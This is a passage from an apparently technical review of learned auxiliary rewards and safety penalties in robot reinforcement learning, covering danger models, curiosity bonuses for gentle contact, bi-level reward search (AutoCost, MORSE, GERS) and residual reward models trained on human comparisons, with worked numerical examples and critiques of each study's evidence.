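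An earlier version of their danger signal, which judged single images, always gave some penalty, even when there was no danger. The penalty averaged about half a point per step, so the agent did best by ending the attempt early. Attempts lasted 61 steps on average, compared with 115 for an agent with no danger model.

The version that judged three-step sequences avoided this. With thresholds of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.95, attempts lasted an average of 129, 135 and 108 steps out of a possible 150. Sanchez and colleagues say the lowest threshold made the agent too cautious, so that it avoided anything resembling an approach to the street. They found that the highest allowed more risk and more visits to the goal.

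The results only partly support this account. The middle threshold, not the lowest, produced the longest attempts, and the average task reward was 0.001 or less at every setting. A method that starts from a known good policy scores about 0.77 on the same task. The danger signal changed how long the agent survived, but no threshold produced an agent that could reliably complete the task. Safe success is therefore a better basis for choosing the threshold than survival time.

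### Adding uncertainty to the danger score

A danger model may give a low score to a hazard simply because it has never seen one like it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, address this by including the model's uncertainty in the penalty. Their system, SAGE, trains several networks to predict the next state and the chance of a safety violation. Its danger score is

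F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂

where ĉ is the predicted chance of a violation, σ̂ is a scaled measure of uncertainty, and β, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between them. SAGE also rolls its predictions forward a few steps to catch delayed harm. As in intrinsic fear, it subtracts λF from the learning target, and it adds a large fixed penalty when a violation actually occurs.

The uncertainty term can create the false alarm in the room example. With β = 0.5, no predicted harm and an uncertainty of 0.1, F is 0.05. The robot would receive that penalty on every step of a long, safe route through an unfamiliar part of the room. SAGE measures uncertainty by averaging the spread that each network predicts, but that spread partly reflects how random the surroundings are. Disagreement between the networks would be a more direct sign that they lack training data.

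SAGE also responds to unfamiliar situations by handing control to an expert, which can be a person, a rule-based controller or another policy. The expert takes over when F passes a threshold, and the threshold falls when the networks have recently predicted badly. SAGE then trains on what the expert did, so it can learn from a near miss without waiting for a crash.

Hu, Huang and their co-authors tested the idea well beyond Atari, including in driving simulations and on a real mobile robot. They report fewer safety violations, with task performance close to that of strong baselines. But the system also relies on an expert's interventions, so the overall results can't be credited to the learned penalty alone.

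### Rewarding curiosity about gentle contact

A penalty on approaching danger is a poor fit for a robot hand, which has to touch things to be useful. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a hand to press a block with more than 5 N of force without hitting it hard. Their reward has three parts:

r′ = task reward + impact penalty + surprise bonus

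They wrote the impact penalty by hand. For each fingertip, impact m is the increase in force from one step to the next, or zero if the force falls. The penalty is

−m × 1 / (1 + e^(−2(m − 2)))

with m in newtons. It is tiny for small increases and close to −m for large ones. A sudden jump from 0 to 5 N costs 4.99, while five increases of 1 N cost about 0.60 in total. Since finishing the task earns 1, the sudden press returns about −4 and the gradual one about 0.4, ignoring discounting.

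Pressing gradually is better than doing nothing, but the robot first has to discover how. Its early movements were clumsy, so the hand incurred large penalties before it earned the task reward. In simulation, policies trained with only the task reward and impact penalty learned never to touch the block.

The surprise bonus, which is the learned auxiliary reward, encourages the hand to keep touching things rather than avoid contact. Five networks learn to predict the impact penalty for each action, and the robot earns more when the actual penalty is one to which they gave a low probability.

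A bonus for every surprising impact would reward violent ones too. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues blend surprise and penalty according to how hard the contact was:

penalty + bonus = A × surprise + (1 − A) × penalty

A is close to 1 for a light touch and close to 0 for a hard blow. The robot therefore earns a bonus for unfamiliar light touches, while hard blows still receive nearly the full penalty. The bonus requires an impact, so the robot can't earn it by waving its hand in the air.

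The main advantage of penalty-based surprise over the more common dynamics-based surprise is that it encourages gentle contact. Dynamics-based surprise rewards the robot when it mispredicts its next state, and a hand with 24 joints can reach many surprising positions without touching anything. In simulation with no task reward, dynamics-based surprise led the hand to explore unusual poses with little contact, while penalty-based surprise led to more gentle touching.

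The formula measures surprise as the negative logarithm of a probability density, which can be negative. If the networks predict a penalty exactly, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the surprise is about −1.4. The penalty for a familiar light touch could then exceed the task reward of 1. Designers who reuse the formula may want to check its range and consider a floor at zero.

### Results on the simulated and physical hand

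In simulation, policies trained on the task reward alone quickly learned to press the block but hit it hard. When the impact penalty was added, only the policies trained with penalty-based surprise succeeded. They learned about as fast as the policies with no impact penalty and pressed far more gently. Huang and colleagues ran five random seeds for each version.

They then made the block fragile, so that any impact above 3 N ended the attempt with a reward of −0.5, while success earned 5, five times the task reward in the first experiment. Policies trained on the task reward alone still learned to avoid the block after breaking it a few times. Policies trained with penalty-based surprise again learned faster than those trained with dynamics-based surprise.

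The physical tests used a Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five tendon-driven fingers, and a foam block with a force sensor. With three seeds and 25,000 training steps, the hand learned the ordinary press with penalty-based surprise, but not with the impact penalty alone or dynamics-based surprise. It also learned the fragile version more consistently with penalty-based surprise than with the alternatives.

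This is unusually direct evidence for a combined reward on real hardware, because the comparison changes the added reward and keeps the task the same. But the tasks were very simple, and pressing a block suits a method that encourages touch. The safety measure also covered only impact, so a hand that slowly built up a crushing force would receive almost no penalty.

Huang and colleagues would have preferred to learn the acceptable level of impact from actual damage, but they didn't have enough examples. Simulation can now supply some. *OopsieVerse* (2026) computes damage to objects in a simulator and subtracts a weighted damage penalty from the task reward. On a plate-placing task, training from scratch with that penalty gave over 80% safe task completion, compared with almost none for the task reward alone. The penalty comes from a formula, not a trained model, so it is a useful baseline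 for a learned penalty. The result also suggests that a contact penalty doesn't always need a curiosity bonus.

### Computing danger from known dynamics

A robot may not need accidents to learn from if the designer can already predict how it moves. *C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) computes a safety signal from how much freedom of movement the robot has left. From the current state, the program simulates many control sequences for a short time, such as one second. It removes those that end in a collision and estimates the volume V that the robot can still reach. A fast drone facing a wall has a smaller V than a slow one in the same place, because fewer of its possible paths avoid the wall.

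They multiply this signal by the task reward instead of adding it:

r = r_task × log(cV)

Here c is a safety coefficient, unrelated to the collision penalty in the room. The logarithm is positive only if V is above 1/c, so a smaller c demands more free space. (The paper gives the threshold as c, but the formula implies 1/c.)

In a simulated maze, the resulting policy took a longer, wider path instead of a narrow shortcut. Daubt and Redder also tested a simulated drone on 100 layouts with obstacles of varying size. The success rate rose from 82% with the task reward alone to 99% with c = 0.5, while the average time to clear the obstacle increased from 6.6 to 7.6 seconds. Time spent within 10 cm of an obstacle fell by 86%.

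C-STEP can warn of a collision before the robot has ever had one, and it can't lose that warning later. But it is only as good as its simulation, which has to predict both how the robot moves and which paths end in a collision. It wouldn't account for a slippery floor or a fragile vase unless someone had included those facts. Daubt and Redder didn't compare it with other safe training methods or test it on hardware.

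Unlike subtracting a penalty, multiplying the task reward by log(cV) also makes warnings weaker farther from the target. The task reward in these tests is e^(−distance), with distance in metres, so a warning 4 m from the target has under 2% of the strength it would have at the target. In a tight space where log(cV) is negative, moving closer to the target makes the reward more negative. A designer whose target lies in a narrow place should check that the reward still favours going there.

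### Danger scores from a general-purpose vision model

Another way to avoid collecting accidents is to use a model already trained on large numbers of images and captions. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, use CLIP, a vision-language model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. They keep it frozen, so robot training doesn't change it. CLIP supplies both a reward and a cost. Matches with phrases about safe driving add to the task reward, so they serve as a learned auxiliary reward. Matches with phrases such as "about to crash" instead help set the strength of the safety constraint.

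On the hardest level of a simulated racing task, ordinary constrained training produced a return of 0.7 and a cost of 55.8, against a limit of 25. The full method produced a return of 31.8 and a cost of 22.5. Most of the gain in return came from the added reward. The danger signal alone barely affected the cost, which was 40.7 without it and 40.2 with it.

The cost fell below the limit only when the method also gave less weight to images that CLIP couldn't clearly classify, which halved the return from 63.8 to 31.8. In another test, using unfiltered danger scores to adjust the constraint raised the severe violation rate to 47%. False alarms are therefore a problem for costs too.

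An average danger score can reveal very little about how a car is driving. In the hardest traffic in one of the simulations, CLIP's average score was about 0.60 in all five training runs, although their results ranged widely. With a threshold of 0.5, this score increased the constraint's weight by about the same small amount in every run, regardless of what the car had been doing. The method reduced severe violations from 41% to 26% in medium traffic, where merging cars are visible well before a collision. It showed no clear benefit in easy or hard traffic, which Tetteh and Fleming attribute partly to hazards that the camera sees too late.

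## Learning the added reward from the behaviour it produces

A danger model learns from examples of danger, and its designer finds out how it affects a robot's behaviour only after adding its output to the reward. Another method starts from the behaviour. The designer picks an added reward, trains a robot with it, measures safe success and adjusts the reward to raise that score, so nobody has to label dangerous states.

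Automating this loop gives two nested searches, which researchers call bi-level optimisation. The inner search trains the policy on the current combined reward, and the outer search changes the added reward to improve the outer measure. Training uses the most resources, because a reward can't be scored until a policy has learned at least a little from it.

### Why the best training reward can differ from the goal

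Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gave this search a precise target in 2010. They separate the reward that a program learns from and the fitness F that measures how well its whole life went. The optimal reward is

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)],

where h is the complete history of one particular learner using the reward r, averaged over a set of environments. Fitness plays the part of the outer measure. If the candidates include fitness itself as a reward, the optimal reward can't do worse than that one, by definition.

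An added reward can produce much better results than the task reward alone when the learner has limitations. In one experiment, a simulated bird looked for a worm in three dead-end corridors, and after each meal a new worm appeared in a different corridor. The bird couldn't see a worm until it stood on it, but it planned as though it could see everything relevant. When rewarded only for eating, the bird got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. When it moved at random, it ate about 61. The best reward that Singh and colleagues found put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions the bird hadn't tried recently in that spot, and with it the bird ate about 409 worms. From the weights alone, a reader would guess that the designer cared mostly about novelty, although the goal was for the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

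The novice in the room-crossing example has a similar problem. A collision penalty that suits a trained robot makes a novice stand still, so the best reward to learn from may not be the one that best describes the goal. Potential-based shaping can't provide a lasting correction of this kind because it leaves the best policy unchanged.

An added reward can also produce too much of the behaviour it encourages. In another experiment, the agent had to open boxes to reach food, and the best reward favoured opening a box as well as eating. With some of the other candidate rewards, the agent kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

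Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 rewards for those boxes, which is feasible in a six-by-six grid but not on a robot. Their definition of fitness is still useful because it covers the whole history, including the time spent learning, so a designer can count the collisions a robot has during training. Several later methods score only the trained policy.

### Differentiating through the policy update

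*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) replaces the exhaustive search with a gradient. The method calculates how a small change in the learned reward would alter the next policy update, and how that update would change the outer measure. It uses this gradient to train the reward alongside the policy.

Let θ stand for the parameters of the policy and η for those of the learned reward. The policy takes an ordinary step on the combined reward:

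θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J_combined(θ)

J_combined is the expected return on r_designed + w · r_learned, and α is the step size. In practice the program estimates the gradient from recorded attempts, using

G_combined · ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s)

for each step, where G_combined is the combined return from that step onwards. This makes an action more likely if high rewards followed it.

The outer measure, J_outer, depends on η only through the updated policy θ′, so the chain rule gives

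∇_η J_outer = ∇_θ′ J_outer × ∇_η θ′

The left factor on the right-hand side is the effect of the policy on the outer measure. The other is the effect of the learned reward on the policy update. The old θ and the designed reward don't depend on η, so they drop out of that factor, leaving for each step t

∇_η θ′ = α w Σ γ^(i−t) ∇_η r_learned(s_i, a_i) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t)

with the sum running over every step i from t to the end of the attempt. The reward then takes its own step, of size β:

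η′ = η + β ∇_η J_outer

Estimating the effect of θ′ on the outer measure strictly requires new attempts with the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues reuse the old attempts and correct for the difference between the policies by dividing by the probability the old policy assigned to each action. On a robot, this reuse would halve the number of attempts per update.

In this version, J_outer is the return on the designed reward alone. The policy learns from the sum of the designed and learned rewards, and the learned reward changes only in ways that should increase J_outer.

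### One update by hand

Suppose the robot can cross the room fast or carefully. Its policy has one parameter, θ, and the robot chooses the careful crossing with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), the sigmoid function. When θ = 0, both choices are equally likely. The learned reward adds its only parameter, η, to the reward for crossing carefully.

| | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 1.0 | 0.8 + η |
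| Safe success | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The example starts with η = 0, a policy step size of 1 and a reward step size of 10. The expected training reward is 1 + p(η − 0.2). Its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(η − 0.2), or 0.25 × (−0.2) = −0.05. The policy step moves θ from 0 to −0.05 and p from 0.5 to about 0.488, which makes the fast crossing slightly more likely.

The next step is to update η. Expected safe success is 0.6 + 0.3p, and its slope with respect to θ at the new policy is 0.3 × 0.25, or about 0.075. Raising η by a small amount would have raised the new θ by p(1 − p) = 0.25 times as much. The product of these two numbers, about 0.0187, is the gradient for η, so a step size of 10 moves η to about 0.19. The careful crossing now earns 0.99 in training, almost as much as the fast one.

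A second round brings η to about 0.37, so the careful crossing gets more reward than the fast one. After the fourth policy step, the robot chooses the careful crossing 52% of the time.

This happens only because the outer measure, in the bottom row of the table, includes safety. If the outer measure were the designed reward, as in Zheng and colleagues' version, it would be 1.0 for a fast crossing and 0.8 for a careful one. The same update would then move η to about −0.12, and the learned reward would discourage careful crossings even more than the designed one did.

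The example also shows that the method can correct a poor reward while the robot is still experimenting, but barely can once the robot has stopped. The factor p(1 − p) enters the update to η twice, once through the policy's response to the reward and once through the outer measure's response to the policy. If the robot has settled on the fast crossing and tries the careful one only 1% of the time, the update is about 0.0003 instead of 0.19, roughly 640 times smaller.

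Real updates are noisier because the robot has to estimate both slopes from its attempts. Each attempt on the room's long route has a 0.5% chance of a collision, so 20 attempts have less than a 10% chance of including one. A designer may need very large batches, or an outer measure that also counts near misses.

In the example, η can also grow without limit. Zheng and colleagues keep the output of their learned reward between −1 and 1, so w limits its influence.

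### Results in games and simulated robots

Zheng and colleagues first tested the method on 15 Atari games, with the change in game score as the designed reward. They ran each version five times, for 50 million training steps per run. The learned reward improved the final score on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine. A simpler alternative, a constant bonus for staying alive, did better than the learned reward on two games, Space Invaders and Asterix.

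The comparison gave the learned reward an unfair advantage. For each game, Zheng and colleagues tried six values of w and four of another setting and reported the best result, but they ran the plain learner on its default settings. Picking the best of 24 combinations would make even a useless addition look good on some games.

Their tests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, avoid that problem by using the same settings for every robot. They made five walking and running tasks harder by accumulating the designed reward and delivering it every 20 steps. Over ten runs each, adding the learned reward improved performance on four tasks and reduced it on Ant, a four-legged robot. They also trained policies on the learned reward alone. Compared with policies trained on the sum of both rewards, these did about as well on three tasks, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah, so the learned reward had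 captured much of the task by itself.

These results established that a reward can be learned from the behaviour it produces while the policy is still training. They are not evidence about safety, because the outer measure was the task reward throughout and Zheng and colleagues did not count collisions or other harms.

### Evolving a cost until the violations stop

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) used violations as the outer measure. They started from the finding that constrained training in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, still produced violations after it had settled, even with the cost limit set to zero.

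They tried two algorithms, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, which raises the weight on cost for as long as cost exceeds the limit. Hand-made remedies affected the two differently. Setting the cost limit to −1, which no policy can meet, stopped CPO's violations but took away much of its reward, and it made no difference to PPO-Lagrangian. Adding a cost to every step towards the nearest hazard also stopped CPO's violations and lowered its reward, but with PPO-Lagrangian it brought violations close to zero and kept the reward satisfactory. This agrees with Singh and colleagues' point that the best signal depends on the learner.

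AutoCost searches for a learned cost, c_learned, to add to the true one:

minimise V_c(π*), where π* maximises V_r(π) subject to V_(c + c_learned)(π) ≤ 0

V_r is the expected return and V_c is the expected total of true violations. Here the added term goes into the constraint instead of the reward, but the two nested searches are the same.

The search needs no gradient. It starts with 50 random cost functions, each a 41-parameter network that takes distance-sensor readings as input. For each cost function, it trains one policy with CPO and another with PPO-Lagrangian, then averages their true violations. It keeps the best 10% of the cost functions, makes altered copies of them by adding noise or rescaling their parameters, and repeats.

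A robot that never moves would satisfy the formula, since it commits no violations. The selection rule reduces the risk of choosing such a robot because, once more than 10% of the candidates reach zero violations, the program keeps the ones whose policies earn the most task reward.

The search ran on one task, in which a simple wheeled robot had to reach a goal without entering hazard zones. He and colleagues then used the winning cost function unchanged in other settings:

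- **Tasks:** reaching a goal, or pushing a box to it.
- **Hazards:** zones the robot mustn't enter, or pillars it mustn't touch.
- **Robots:** the original one, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo.

After training had settled, every policy averaged zero violations over five random seeds, except CPO's on Doggo, where CPO couldn't learn the task with or without the added cost. This average doesn't guarantee zero violations in future runs, and the robots still had violations while they were learning. The policies also earned less task reward than those trained on the true cost alone.

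A map of the evolved cost shows high values in a ring around each hazard, so the search arrived at a safety margin much like the hand-written proximity term in the pillar study. He et al. compared the evolved cost with margins they set by hand. The largest, which they call 3x, also reached zero violations with both algorithms, so the evolved cost was no safer, but its policies earned much more reward.

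The hand-set version requires the size of each hazard and the robot's distance from it, whereas the evolved one uses only the sensor readings. But the search took 54.1 hours, about 14 times as long as the 3.8 hours for an ordinary training job on the same task and machine. A designer who can measure distances might reasonably use some of that time to try a few margins by hand.

A well-placed margin may not fully explain the zero. He et al. note that neither algorithm brought the total of true and added cost down to the limit. The network's sigmoid output is always above zero, so no policy could have met a limit of zero. In PPO-Lagrangian, the weight on cost keeps rising as long as the limit is exceeded. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a penalty that grows throughout training, and anyone reusing the method should check whether the result depends on when training stops.

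He and colleagues also trained policies on the evolved cost alone. These policies had far fewer violations than those trained only on the true cost, but they didn't reach zero. The evolved cost worked best when added to the true cost, which is how it had been developed.

### Waiting for the policy to settle

In December 2025, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics*, applied bi-level optimisation to rewards with up to nine terms. Their method, MORSE, leaves every term hand-written and learns only how much each one counts ("Counting how much manual tuning is saved" covers what people still have to supply). The reward is

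r = w₀(s) r_task + w₁(s) r₁ + … + w_n(s) r_n

where a network produces the weights from the current state s. This is more flexible than a single set of coefficients, since a penalty on sudden movement could count for more beside a chair than in the open. The outer measure is the share of attempts that meet a written success criterion. (Other systems leave the weights to a teacher agent, which "Setting the balance between the two rewards" describes.)

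Where Zheng and colleagues look one policy update ahead, MORSE tries to account for complete retraining. Once the policy has settled at θ*, the slope of its training return with respect to θ is zero. If the reward parameters φ change a little, θ* has to shift so that the slope is zero again. Writing that condition out gives the implicit gradient,

dθ*/dφ = −H⁻¹ M

H contains the second derivatives of the training return with respect to the policy parameters θ, and M describes how the return's gradient with respect to θ changes with φ. (The published formula defines H using second derivatives with respect to the reward parameters instead, which looks like a mistake.) Multiplying dθ*/dφ by the gradient of the outer measure with respect to θ gives the direction in which to change φ.

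Suppose that η is 0.2 for the two-action robot, so that both crossings earn 1.0, and that training also subtracts 0.25θ² to keep the policy from becoming too certain. The policy then settles at θ = 0, where H is −0.5 and M is 0.25. The implicit gradient is therefore 0.5, so raising η by 0.1 would move the settled θ by about 0.05. The one-step calculation gave a gradient of 0.25, half as large, because it stops after a single update.

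Inverting H is the hard part. A policy with 10,000 parameters has an H with 100 million entries. MORSE approximates the inverse with the first few terms of a series:

A⁻¹ ≈ I + (I − A) + (I − A)² + …

With A = −H = 0.5, the first five terms of the series sum to 1.94, and the true value is 2. But the series converges only if every eigenvalue of A lies between 0 and 2, and outside that range each extra term makes the answer worse. Xie and colleagues advise monitoring the series and skipping the update if it diverges. They also advise letting the policy converge before each change of weights, because the derivation assumes the slope is zero.

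### Jumping to new weights

A good gradient doesn't help much if the starting weights are poor. Xie and colleagues show this with a version of CartPole in which the cart has to balance a pole for 100 steps while moving right. The reward has four terms:

- 100 for surviving all 100 steps
- 1 for each step survived
- 1 for each step far enough to the right
- −1 whenever the action matches what a standard balancing controller would do

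The last term was chosen to work against the task. Over ten runs, learning the weights by gradient gave a 30% success rate. Resetting the weights to new random values after every five updates raised this to 50%. The best fixed weights found by grid search also reached about 50%.

Resets help because the outer measure records only success or failure. If the current weights produce a policy that always fails, slightly different weights will too, so the gradient contains no information about how to improve them. The robot that has nearly stopped trying the careful crossing has the same problem.

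MORSE resets its reward weights selectively. At set intervals, the program checks whether success has stopped improving. If so, it switches to new weights with a probability of one minus the success rate, so a policy that succeeds 90% of the time has a 10% chance of a switch. It draws 1,000 candidates at random and favours those unlike any it has tried. To measure novelty, it trains one network to copy the output of another, fixed network on past weights. A large copying error indicates that the candidate is unlike those weights. After a switch, the program also resets the part of the policy that chooses actions, because a policy that has settled into one way of behaving adapts badly to a new reward.

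Xie and colleagues tested the timing and the novelty measure separately on 30 artificial landscapes, where finding the best weights scores 1 and no policy needs training. Following the gradient alone scored 0.66 on average. Adding novelty-guided jumps at fixed intervals lowered the average to 0.50, because the jumps kept moving the search away from good weights. MORSE scored 0.87, and a version that kept its timing but jumped at random scored 0.84, so most of the gain came from the timing. In their robot tests, novelty seemed to matter more on the harder tasks.

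### MORSE on simulated robots

The main tests covered eight simulated tasks, including a quadcopter, a four-legged robot with nine reward terms and an arm that lifts a cube. Across eight runs of each task, MORSE reached success rates comparable to those of hand-tuned weights and beat the gradient alone. When Xie and colleagues widened the range of allowed weights in the MuJoCo tasks, the gradient's performance fell sharply, while MORSE's stayed about the same. Without the jumps, replacing the implicit gradient with a meta-gradient, the type of method Zheng and colleagues use, made little difference, probably because both got stuck in the same places.

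The researchers' definition of success restricts what the comparison can show. They first trained policies on the hand-tuned weights, recorded how hard or how abruptly those policies moved, and set the success limits from those recordings. In the MuJoCo tasks, they chose the limits so that the hand-tuned policy would succeed more than 90% of the time, which left MORSE little room to do better. The designer of a new robot also has no finished policy from which to copy the limits.

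The limits provide some safety by capping things like effort and jerky movement, but none of them counts collisions, and none of the tests used a physical robot. MORSE would also be awkward to run directly on a physical robot, because each jump discards much of what the policy has learned, so the robot moves clumsily again until it relearns.

Xie and colleagues suggest searching for the weights in a simple simulation and then training the final policy from scratch under more varied conditions. They tried this with the quadcopter, using weights from eight searches and randomising its mass and starting pose in the second stage. The results were again comparable to those of the hand-tuned reward. If the interval between jumps is too short, the program discards promising weights before the policy has adapted to them, and if the interval is too long, the program tries too few alternatives.

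### Scoring rewards on conditions held back from training

A reward that produces safe behaviour in one simulator may not do so in another. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training policies in one environment and scoring the reward in others. Its method, GERS, adds a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings and actions to the designed reward and evolves the weights.

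Each generation has 60 candidates. For each, the program trains a policy for 81,920 steps in the standard simulator, then measures its designed return in 25 validation environments, where the body's mass and the floor's friction (or gravity, for the pendulum) range from a tenth to three times their normal values. The evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES uses the ranking to propose the next 60 candidates. The best policy of each generation becomes the starting point for the next.

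The table gives the average return in 100 further environments not used for training or selection. Randomised training trains directly in the standard simulator and the 25 validation environments.

| Task | Standard training | Randomised training | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

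GERS had a higher average than standard training on every task, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No difference could have been significant with five runs per method, because Usaratniwart and colleagues required a p-value below 0.00625 and the smallest their test can produce with that many runs is 0.0079. They got that value on the pendulum and Hopper, which means that every GERS run beat every standard run on those tasks.

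More seriously, the evolved reward may not be what improves the results. GERS trains 6,000 policies over 100 generations and repeatedly selects the one with the best validation score, which could improve results even if the reward never changed. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the search with a fixed reward. The search also uses about 490 million training steps, compared with 30 million for standard training and 50 million for randomised training. If a designer can train policies in the varied environments, randomising them takes far fewer steps and performed about as well.

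The outer measure was again task reward, and harm was not recorded. But the method needs only one number from each environment, which could be safe success. In the pillar study, the proximity term clearly raised safe success only when the pillars were wider than in training, so a search that evaluated rewards only on the training layout would have missed the term's benefit. The final test would still need layouts not used in the search, because evolution can also overfit to validation environments.

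The form of GERS's added reward would also need to change. A weighted sum of raw readings can favour lower speed or a lower body, but it can't create a penalty that peaks at an obstacle and fades on both sides unless distance to the obstacle is one of the readings.

### Reusing a learned reward on new tasks

A search that takes a lot of computation is easier to justify if the resulting reward works on more than one task. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a reward network for this purpose. The network's actions are the rewards it gives the robot, and its own reward is higher when the robot does well over its whole learning period. The method doesn't differentiate through the policy update, so it is simpler and works with any learning algorithm, though the signal may be noisier than a meta-gradient.

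They tested it on simulated arms that had to reach a point, close a door or press a button. After training on 50 variations of a task, the reward network helped newly initialised policies learn 50 other variations. With only 4,000 steps of training each, these policies succeeded more often than policies trained on the hand-designed reward. But success rates were considerably lower when the network was trained on ten types of task, such as opening a window, and tested on new types, such as pulling a lever. A designer could probably reuse such a reward for variations of the same task, such as a door in a new position, but not for a different type of task.

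This learned reward replaces the designed one during training, so any collision penalty in the designed reward would be lost unless the designer added it back. Pappalardo and colleagues measured success but not harm. Their outer measure covers the whole learning period, as fitness did for Singh and colleagues, so it could also include collisions during learning, which matter most with a real robot.

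## Learning the missing part from human preferences and demonstrations

Searching over rewards requires a separate measure of success that a program can compute, and nobody has a formula for how unpleasant a handover feels. But a person who watches two attempts can often pick the better one, and a skilled operator can do a job safely without being able to list the rules. These preferences and demonstrations can both be used to train the missing part of a reward.

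### Correcting a designed reward with comparisons

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep the designer's reward fixed and train a network to correct it. They call the designed reward the prior, because it is the best guess before any feedback arrives. The combined reward is

r(s, a) = r_prior(s, a) + r_learned(s, a, r_prior(s, a))

The training data are pairs of clips from the robot's attempts, each 50 steps long, with a label for the better clip. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, predicts that label from the rewards:

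P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

R(A) is the combined reward summed over clip A. Only the difference between the totals matters, so equal totals give 50% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −log P(the chosen clip preferred to the other)

averaged over all the comparisons. A confident wrong prediction has a large loss, so those pairs change the network most.

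The network also receives the prior reward as an input, so it doesn't have to work out what it is correcting from the state and action alone. This makes a correction such as "reverse the prior" easy to represent. Cao and colleagues tried a prior with its sign flipped, which rewarded a simulated arm for staying away from its target. The corrected reward still led to 100% success at pressing a button, although on a door-unlocking task it learned more slowly than a method with no prior. (These tests changed the prior, so they don't isolate the benefit of the extra input.)

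Keeping the prior fixed also avoids a training problem. When Cao and colleagues took a reward learned from demonstrations and retrained it on comparisons, success at the button task stalled at 20%, because switching to a new loss left the network with almost no gradient. When they held the same reward fixed and added a correction, success reached 100%.

### A worked comparison

Suppose the room-crossing robot's designed reward has no collision penalty, so the short route scores 8 and the careful one 6. The uncorrected model gives

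P(careful preferred) = 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12

If nine out of ten raters choose the careful route, the loss is lowest when the model gives that choice a probability of 90%. This requires the careful route to lead by log(9), or about 2.2. It starts 2 behind, so the correction has to raise its score by about 4.2 relative to the other route. This cuts the loss from 2.13 to 0.11 on each comparison where the rater chose the careful route.

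The comparison determines the size of the correction but not which steps receive it. The network could add 0.105 to each of the 40 steps on the careful route, or subtract 0.84 from each of the five steps beside the chairs on the short one. Both fit the labels equally well, but with the first, the robot would gain reward by lingering in the open, because the bonus slightly exceeds the time penalty of 0.1 per step.

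*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) adds two terms to the loss that favour subtracting from the designed reward over adding to it. If the designed reward already ranks a pair of attempts correctly, one term keeps the learned correction close to zero on both. If it ranks them wrongly, the other term keeps the correction close to zero on the preferred attempt, so most of the change falls on the rejected one. Both terms fade during training so that the correction can still raise the designed reward if it was too harsh.

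The scale of the designed reward matters too. If it scored the routes 80 and 60, the model would give the careful route a chance of about two in a billion, and raising that to 90% would take a correction of 22.2. Cao and colleagues limit the correction to between −1 and 1 per step, so penalising the five steps beside the chairs wouldn't be enough. They rescale priors that vary too widely for the correction to outweigh.

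### What the experiments measured

Cao and colleagues ran experiments on eight simulated tasks, including opening a door, sweeping a puck into a hole and walking on two or four legs. Each run used between 500 and 10,000 comparisons, which a script labelled using the task's true reward. The robot had no access to that reward. The main baseline was PEBBLE, which learns the whole reward from comparisons. Adding the correction to a prior generally led to faster learning, whether the prior was a hand-written formula, code from the language model GPT-5 or a reward learned from demonstrations.

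The prior and the correction both contributed. On two tasks, policies trained on a prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, compared with 100% for policies trained on the corrected prior. A poor prior still slowed learning. GPT-5's reward for the two-legged walker awarded as much as half the maximum reward for standing still at the right height, so the network had to cancel that incentive before the robot would walk.

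The prior also offered some protection against bad labels. When the script flipped 10% of its answers on the button task, the baseline succeeded 16% of the time, while the version with a corrected hand-written prior succeeded 99% of the time. When it flipped 15%, the success rates fell to 2% and 46%.

Only one experiment, a window-opening task, used labels from people. Five volunteers made 400 comparisons, and learning was again faster with the corrected prior than with PEBBLE. To help with close calls, the screen showed each clip's total reward. This total was apparently calculated from the true reward, which a real project wouldn't have. In some comparisons, though, most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip because the other looked clumsy.

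For the physical tests, Cao and colleagues trained policies in simulation with scripted labels and then ran them on a Franka Panda arm without further training.

| Task | Simulated training steps | PEBBLE success | Corrected prior success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a cube | 150,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Push it to a goal | 600,000 | 50% | 70% |
| Push it to a goal | 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Pick it up and move it | 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

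The paper describes 100 trials behind each figure, but some of its other rates, such as 33.3%, can't come from 100 trials.

These experiments measured success and return, not safety. A push counted as a success if the cube ended within 5 cm of the goal, no matter how hard the arm pushed it. The results are good evidence that comparisons can repair a task reward with fewer labels than learning it from scratch would take, but they don't show that the repaired reward reduces harm. "Counting how much manual tuning is saved" covers the effort those labels take.

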